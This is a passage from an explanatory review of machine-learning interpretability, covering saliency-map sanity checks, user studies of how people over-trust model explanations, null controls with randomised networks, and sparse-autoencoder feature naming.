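They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical. All the images in this table contained the tag.

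| Saliency method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when the model ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the sound model than for the faulty one. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about which model had produced the map.

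Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. On such bone-age images, the similarity between the faulty and sound models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak, for three of the methods. The maps differed, but so may those of any two separately trained models, and an engineer would normally have only one model to examine. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

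The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who were not warned about bad cues, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Explanations made these participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only TCAV explanations brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, so the user has to name the suspected cue.

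*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Both papers could be right if explanations contain information about a cue that people do not notice unaided.

A newer approach tests so many concepts that the user need not suspect any of them. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, used it on OpenFlamingo, a family of models that answer questions about pictures:

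1. Take about 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms, and have a second model score how well each word fits each image.
2. For each word, find the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activity that best tracks those scores.
3. Measure how much a small push in that direction changes the probability that OpenFlamingo calls a skin lesion malignant, and rank the words.

Among the top results was "purpura/petechiae", the medical terms for spots of bleeding under the skin. But the images that best fitted this concept showed blue and purple ink, the same kind of marking that misled the skin-cancer network described earlier. A dermatologist who saw only the concept's name could easily have taken it as a sign that the model had learned some medicine.

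The ranking also implied a more specific pattern: ink should raise the predicted risk for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only without examples. Janizek and colleagues drew purple dots on generated pictures of skin and found this pattern. This was a consequence test, which checks a separate prediction that the explanation implies and that nobody used to find the explanation. *RoentMod* (2025) makes similar tests possible for chest X-rays by altering real ones.

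The method worked poorly for concepts about position, such as left and right. This is a serious gap because the cues in the COVID-19 models included image corners and patient positioning, which saliency maps are better at finding.

### Whether a clash is worth more than a match

By the earlier rule, a match multiplies the odds that a finding is true by p/q, where p and q are the chances that true and false findings look plausible. A clash divides the odds by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is again 0.9, the results are:

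| q | A match multiplies the odds by | A clash divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |

A clash with medical knowledge is stronger evidence than a match whenever q is closer to one half than p is, which is probably common in medicine. A match is stronger when experts have made a specific prediction in advance, such as the cardiologists' top three inputs.

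The advantage also depends on sound models rarely producing strange explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues' maps show that sound models can produce them. If sound models produced plausible maps only half the time and faulty ones 40% of the time, a strange map would divide the odds that a model is sound by just 1.2. A strange map is therefore a reason to test the model by swapping the markers or redrawing the ink, and the result of that test is much better evidence than the map.

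The other supposed difference is that people investigate when an explanation contradicts medical knowledge but often stop looking when it agrees. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the cancer curve that nobody questioned, although user studies of trust are also relevant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks also use features of medical images that people can't see, so some cues can't produce a visible contradiction.

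Recent imaging studies have shown that an explanation can match medical knowledge and still be weak evidence that the model uses medically relevant features. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which is where an eye doctor would look. Doctors compare the disc with the smaller cup inside it, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Yet for a model trained on the disc alone, slightly enlarging the visible area in only one class of images raised the AUC from 0.78 to 1.0. So although SHAP highlighted the relevant region, the model may have been using the size of the visible area rather than signs of disease.

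The same team blacked out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays and trained models on what was left. The models reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions tested. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs recognised only 2 of 35 cases. On X-rays from another source, the models' AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to the original collection.

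*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) directly tested whether plausible maps accompany correct predictions. The answer depended on the hospital. For one type of network, predictions with plausible maps were more likely to be correct at one hospital and less likely at another. The study also notes that class activation maps, a popular kind, can't serve as an independent check on many networks. In those networks, the output score is essentially the average of the map's values, so the map only shows the same score spread over the image.

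Researchers can estimate how often a heat map would match the diseased area by chance. A map may overlap a tumour just because of how the image is laid out, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) observes in a study of breast scans. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) therefore compares a map's overlap with the diseased area against its overlap with boxes in the wrong place. It also compares maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, and covers patches of the image one at a time to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every medical vision-language model it examined failed at least one of these tests, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

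### When the expert is wrong

A clash can also mean that the expert is mistaken. In a mild example from the pneumonia data, medical experts had divided inputs such as age into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues made their model use those ranges instead of learning its own curves, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* gives a more striking example. Radiologists had reported 38 chest X-rays as normal, although laboratory tests showed that the patients had COVID-19. Seven other radiologists read the images for the study, and none identified more than two as COVID-19, whereas the model identified 17. The model raised a false alarm for 3.4% of uninfected patients. At that rate, it would have flagged one or two of the 38 by chance.

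Heat maps from this model highlighted lung lesions. A radiologist who saw a normal lung would presumably have rejected such a map, and would have been wrong about the disease in many of these patients. The laboratory test is the evidence in the model's favour, because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. It doesn't show that the model found real lesions, since a difference in how hospitals imaged infected patients could also have helped. The model's AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside collections, a much smaller drop than the COVIDx network's. Testing the model on the same 38 images with the lungs blacked out would help show how much of its success came from the lungs.

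## How data scientists read explanations

Doctors can sometimes catch a bad model by objecting to its explanation, but the data scientist who built the model usually reads the explanation first. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists catch bad models this way. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their everyday work, watched eleven use interpretability tools, and then surveyed 197.

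The team identified six common problems from the interviews and built all of them into the observed sessions. Participants examined a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For a tenth of the people above that threshold, the team had replaced the real age with 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38.

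Six participants used a generalized additive model, the same type as Caruana's pneumonia model, and five used SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees. The team counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or asked for more testing.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model for today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
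| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two inputs, which splits its importance | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants did best on the two problems they could recognise from general experience. Most missed the faults in the data, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the comparison and the SHAP chart used the same altered records, so they would probably have agreed whether or not the ages were right.

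### Charts with the names switched

The survey used the same data, models and tools, but 97 of the 197 participants saw altered charts. Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the input names so that the inputs contributing least to the predictions appeared most important, and vice versa. The altered charts looked as professional as the originals.

Participants who saw the altered charts were just as confident as the other group that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. The groups also gave similar ratings of whether the model was ready to use. Of all participants, 18% rated it below neutral and 14% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. The only clear effect of the alteration was to lower participants' confidence that the model itself was reasonable, especially among those using the additive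 model.

Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One, looking at an altered chart, wrote that being white, college-educated, married and in full-time private work "indicates high income which makes actual sense". Another, looking at a genuine chart, explained that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit assets. The second explanation may be true. But since people could find reasons for both kinds of chart, being able to explain a chart did not show whether it was genuine.

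Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could for the other two types. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident in the explanations and the model, but those correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). But one participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the altered charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties.

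The participants read about someone else's model in a survey that took about 44 minutes. Data scientists usually know their own data better, but they also have more reason to want the model to work.

A later experiment suggests that charts can also discourage people from analysing the data themselves. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners to analyse data on the passengers of the Titanic. Those with SHAP charts or an additive model spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without interpretability tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Participants answered questions such as which change would make the model predict that a certain 37-year-old survivor had died. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 would change the prediction. Raising the age to 70 sounds right but would not change it, because the passenger was in first class.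 The researchers attribute the errors to bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for an answer that seems good enough.

### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe a model when it is right and when it is wrong, the two rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The team ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The team hid the name of the predicted bird or object so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

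Of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training photographs. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Method and photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
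| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM, general | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet, general | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

If a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, learning that a participant believes it raises that chance to 58% with the best of these methods and to 51% with the worst.

An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful, since a heat map may correctly show which part of the photograph caused the error. The table therefore measures how well people can use explanations to catch errors, not how often the explanations are false. Most participants also knew little about machine learning. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the match scores that models such as ProtoPNet use, and grouped the patches in a way that most such models don't. The results for the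 two prototype-based methods may therefore be too pessimistic.

HIVE had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations raised trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) varied the amount of explanation in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They asked 83 people to judge whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. The model was 93.7% accurate, while predicting success for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

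All participants saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the model's developers. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of the additions revealed the rule. When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. No participant fully worked out the rule. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information mentioned possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Most ratings of the model's fairness did not differ significantly between groups, so there is stronger evidence of an effect on people's decisions than on their views of the model's fairness.

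*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested SHAP, LIME and three other tools on biased models, and found that the better people understood an explanation, the less they trusted the model. But *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people often read more into clear and truthful explanations than the explanations contained.

### Language models as interpreters

A language model asked to explain a strange chart will nearly always give a reason, even when a person might not think of one. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied language models that turn SHAP scores into prose. Some of the same researchers had previously generated 660 such texts, which averaged 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The new experiments tested whether the texts helped readers make better judgements.

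The model being explained predicted a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers. In one task, they estimated how far off each prediction was. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP scores and error statistics, and 39.2% when also given a written explanation, a difference well within chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks.

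A control experiment suggested that having a text to read raised readers' confidence regardless of what the text contained. In another task, the team corrupted the inputs to make the predictions unreliable, and readers with a written explanation were less likely to flag the problem.

The readers were two language models far behind the best models of late 2026, so the study is only weak evidence about people or newer systems. But a data scientist can easily run a similar check by giving a language model the real ranking and a shuffled one. If the model explains both equally well, its explanation is no evidence that the real ranking is right.

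### Claims in business research

Published papers also treat explanations of models as facts about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly SHAP. They judged that 42.5% of the papers took the explanations as evidence about the data rather than the model. For example, one paper explained a model that predicts which customers will leave a company, and suggested that customers with high values on the top features were more likely to leave. The rate was 16% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

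To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from known formulas. For each one they tried many kinds of model, kept the best, and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They then scored the explanations in two ways. Direction alignment is how often a change in an input moves its attribution and the true outcome in the same direction. Strength alignment compares the explanation's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking, using Spearman's correlation:

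ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets. With five inputs, that could mean the first and third had swapped places, and so had the fourth and fifth. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

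Many of the claims in those business papers may therefore be true, even though the papers' evidence did not establish them. The simulations probably make the methods look better than they are in practice, because the simulated data included every input that affected the outcome, while a company's records may not include the real reason its customers leave.

As in the retraining experiments, similarly accurate models could rank the inputs quite differently. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset. Strength alignment correlated strongly with agreement between the models' SHAP rankings (0.79), but hardly at all with agreement between their predictions (0.09). Agreement between rankings was a weaker guide to whether the directions were right (0.33). An author can therefore compare rankings across similarly accurate models to spot an unreliable importance ranking. Averaging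 the explanations helped SHAP recover directions, but some severe failures remained.

Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurant survival and then estimated those features' causal effects with a separate method.

### Remedies for uncritical reading

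Making the tools interactive failed to get people to think more carefully in the Titanic experiment, though it seems a natural way to do so. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave some participants dashboards that let them explore the model and change its inputs. These participants also gave inaccurate answers, and they found the work harder. Participants who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical, so a tool that feels easy to use may not be the safest one.

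Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people, rather than ask whether it is convincing. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but those who received useful ones scored higher on puzzles. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 people learned from examples to predict an image classifier's decisions. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none. These tests can identify bad explanation methods, but they don't teach people to read explanations more carefully.

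Kim and colleagues showed participants four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation but with the name of the predicted object hidden, and asked which was correct. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right, far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 26% of the time when it was wrong. On general photographs, showing the names made participants slightly less accurate, possibly because they then preferred heat maps that neatly covered the named object.

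Mixing false explanations with real ones could also be a routine safeguard. Kaur's survey used altered charts only to measure how people read explanations. A team could hide the real chart among three with shuffled names and ask an expert to pick it out. An expert who was guessing would be right one time in four, and right three times in a row one time in 64. Success would show that the real ranking fits the expert's knowledge better than a random one. The test would not reveal a fault such as the replaced ages, because the real chart would contain that fault too.

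There is a good statistical reason to write down a prediction before seeing the explanation, as the example of cardiologists naming three inputs in advance showed, but none of these studies tested whether doing so helps data scientists catch errors. The closest evidence is observational. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists analyse the Titanic data with SHAP. The experts began with hypotheses and used SHAP selectively, while the novices relied on the charts for direction. The novices then scored higher on questions about the model and its explanations, 81% to 74%, but in such a small study that gap could easily be due to chance. The experts stated their hypotheses as they worked but did not have to write them down, so they could revise them after seeing a chart.

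## Untrained networks that yield convincing explanations

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon, their only subject, in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A common type of analysis still found a cluster of voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain) in the salmon's brain cavity that seemed more active during the photographs than between them.

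The analysis tested each voxel separately and counted it as active if p was below 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce such a strong signal less than once in 1,000 tests. With 8,064 voxels, noise should produce about eight active ones, and the team found 16. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to clump, and their number varies a lot from scan to scan. At the same threshold, a typical human scan of about 130,000 voxels would yield about 130 false positives.

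The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, a threshold of 0.05 would become about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%. These corrections were already standard in imaging software, but in a later journal article, Bennett and colleagues found that only 74% of comparable 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had used one. The salmon won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

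In a living volunteer, the same cluster might have been mistaken for a brain region involved in empathy. The error was obvious in the salmon because everyone knew there was nothing to find. Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check, called a null control, on a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, four years before the study with planted hospital tags. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each step they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

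Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several randomization steps, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once if the comparison included each pixel's sign, which indicates whether the pixel counts for or against the predicted class.

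The team also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new digits. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, even though the labels had no relationship to the digits.

Some of these maps look sensible because of how the methods work. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient. Background pixels in a digit image have the value zero, so the map is blank there and shows the digit's shape whatever the network has learned. Image networks also apply small filters across the whole picture. In a simple network of this type, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filters are active. The same filters are active throughout a plain area, but this changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filters are random. Adebayo and colleagues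 show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures. They warn that people who see the highlighted edges as an explanation are at risk of confirmation bias.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may explain some of the failures. If a picture contains a single object, a correct map of a trained network and a map of a random network may both highlight that object. They made pictures that paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both halves for an untrained network. The method therefore responds to the weights on at least some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the check, done carefully, is too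 easy to pass to help choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. The check rewards maps that change when the network is randomised, so a method that produced only random noise would get an excellent score. It also penalises some maps for being faithful. If the lower layers of a network ignore the surface of a lake, no setting of the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so faithful maps made before and after randomising the upper layers should both show the lake as irrelevant. When the team covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the output, guided backpropagation identified those parts better than plain gradients, which had passed the check.

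The point about the lake is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even then. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that a method's result can also depend on how the researcher draws the random weights. Weight randomisation is useful for finding methods that may be ignoring the model, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

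### Readable features in random language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which successive layers transform. The numbers at a given layer are hard to interpret individually because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It approximates the list x at one layer as a sum:

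x ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one feature for the current token. The autoencoder has far more features than x has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Training adjusts the autoencoder until the sum closely reproduces x, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. To grade the description, researchers often give a language model passages with certain tokens marked and have it use the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

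Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared these scores for trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and scored 100 features from each. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x, with 32 active at a time. The random versions included Pythia before training and copies with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. As a control, the team also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise.

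For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored relatively low, so their scores still distinguished them from trained ones. An earlier study also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models.

The features from random models look reasonable until one reads the passages that activate them. One feature is active on the token "Christian", and its label mentions nouns "often related to religion or technology", but two of its three top passages are about Hans Christian Andersen. Another is active on "trainers", and its label describes people who train others, but one of its top passages is about shoes and another is about medical simulators. Each feature responds to a particular string of letters rather than to the concept in its label.

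This is possible because a token normally has the same embedding wherever it appears, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. Suppose that x is a sum of a few directions, as in the formula above, and that a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W. The result is

Wx ≈ z1·(W·d1) + z2·(W·d2) + … + zm·(W·dm)

Multiplication changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve this structure or add to it. Replacing the embeddings with noise removes the structure, which would explain why the control did so badly.

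They did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log2 p_t

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some features of trained models responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, as one would expect of features that represent concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

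### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such results call for treating interpretability claims in general as statistical inferences. Its opening example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged each sentence's activations and looked for components that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found many correlations with p below 0.05. As in the dead salmon study, they deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive one.

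They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would not necessarily remove this result, because a random BERT still receives the words of the review. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. Unlike the salmon's active voxels, which were noise, a random BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent it.

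The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an analyst describes a curve with a straight line.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the models that divided their reliance differently between two copies of x.
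- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by showing that a probe can read sentiment and concluding that the network uses it.

The film-review example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Larger samples and standard corrections help with the estimation error, and random networks can expose much of the mismatch. None of these solves non-identifiability, which the paper calls the deepest problem. For that, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or making new kinds of measurement that could tell them apart.

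### The null-control test

The paper also sets out a formal test against random networks:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Make B randomised versions of the network and apply the whole method to each, including training a new probe.
4. Count the randomised networks whose statistic is at least as large as the trained network's, and calculate

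p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The formula works because the trained network would be one more random draw if training made no difference. Its score would then be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099.

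Testing every layer separately can bring back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. For a network with twelve layers, the Bonferroni correction requires p below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomised networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each randomised network requires only one test, so it takes fewer randomised networks.

The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each time.

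| What the probe predicts | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Better at every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better at every layer | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of named places (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | Significantly better by the final layers |

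BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probes used 1,000 sentences, which may be too few to detect a small advantage, and the advantage grew in the later layers. But a researcher who compared BERT only with guessing would have reported a large effect at every layer.

For the place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates (R² = 0.45), and still accounted for 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. This improvement was not due to chance, because the trained network's score in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations above the average for the randomised networks. The embeddings, however, scored about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Anyone who used guessing as the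 baseline would have credited the layers with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

Authors can also use randomised networks to estimate the chance that a false finding looks plausible, which they rarely do. If an expert accepts the explanations from 17 of 20 random networks, that chance is about 85% for the claim that training produced the pattern. The expert's approval of the trained network's explanation could then multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

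### Choosing what to randomise

A random network still has its architecture and its inputs, and both contain real structure. Adebayo and colleagues point out that even untrained image networks can help with tasks such as removing noise from a picture. Critics can therefore argue that a method that finds structure in a random network may be describing that network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility for sparse autoencoders. Similarly, the outer layers of BERT may still contain information about parts of speech even though they failed the test. Much of that information is available from the tokens themselves, and a trained network may well use it.

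Failing the test therefore means that the evidence doesn't show a contribution from whatever the researcher randomised, so the null should match the claim. An explanation that fails could still be true.

| What the researcher randomises | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether training made any difference |
| The layers but not the embeddings | Whether the layers add anything to the embeddings |
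| The labels given to a probe | Whether the activations are related to the labels at all |
| The sparse autoencoder | Whether the autoencoder's own training matters |

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version kept the features' directions at their random starting values throughout training, another kept the weights that determine which text activates each feature random, and a third let the directions move within a limit. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The third version was not a purely random control, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

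Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that generated them.

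One null can't replace another. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, used three controls for three kinds of evidence, and each control exposed a defect that the others would have missed.

### What beating a null establishes

A low p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, so training probably mattered, but the researcher may still have misdescribed what the network learned. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test that links sparse-autoencoder features to particular tokens rejected all 16 nulls, but removing features from the model supported the link for only 45% of the features that passed.

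Many of the misleading models described earlier would easily pass a comparison with a null model. A COVID-19 network that had learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from would outperform any random network on images from the same source. The pneumonia model's asthma curve would also stand out clearly from the nulls, because models trained on shuffled outcomes would not systematically give asthma patients a lower risk. The test would correctly show that the model had learned the pattern from the records, but not that asthma patients would be safe at home.

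## Features named after concepts in language models

Researchers usually name a feature of a language model after the passages that activate it most. If those passages all concern court cases, they might call it the "law" feature. The name describes the text that activates the feature, but readers easily take it to mean that the model uses the feature when it writes about the law. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that names derived from activating passages fail to capture how a feature affects the model's output. Names based on both the passages and evidence about the output worked best.

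A feature's name can therefore beat every null control and still be wrong about what the feature does. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tianyu Wu measured how often this happens.

### Naming a feature, then removing it

Wu trained a sparse autoencoder on each of four layers, two in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and two in one with 410 million. Wu used 60% of the 1,200 Wikipedia passages to train the autoencoders, 20% to name the features and 20% to test the names. Using separate passages for naming and testing matters because a name that fits a feature by chance in one set is unlikely to fit it in the other.

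Each feature's "concept" was a single token that tended to come next when the feature was active:

enrichment = P(token comes next, given that the feature is active) / P(token comes next)

If "court" is one token in 1,000 overall but one in 50 when a feature is active, the enrichment is 20. Wu required an enrichment above 4 and a token that occurred at least 60 times. Between 605 and 1,453 features per layer qualified, and Wu took the 150 most enriched from each layer, 600 in all. A single token is a much simpler concept than law or sarcasm, so the results may not apply to features named after such concepts.

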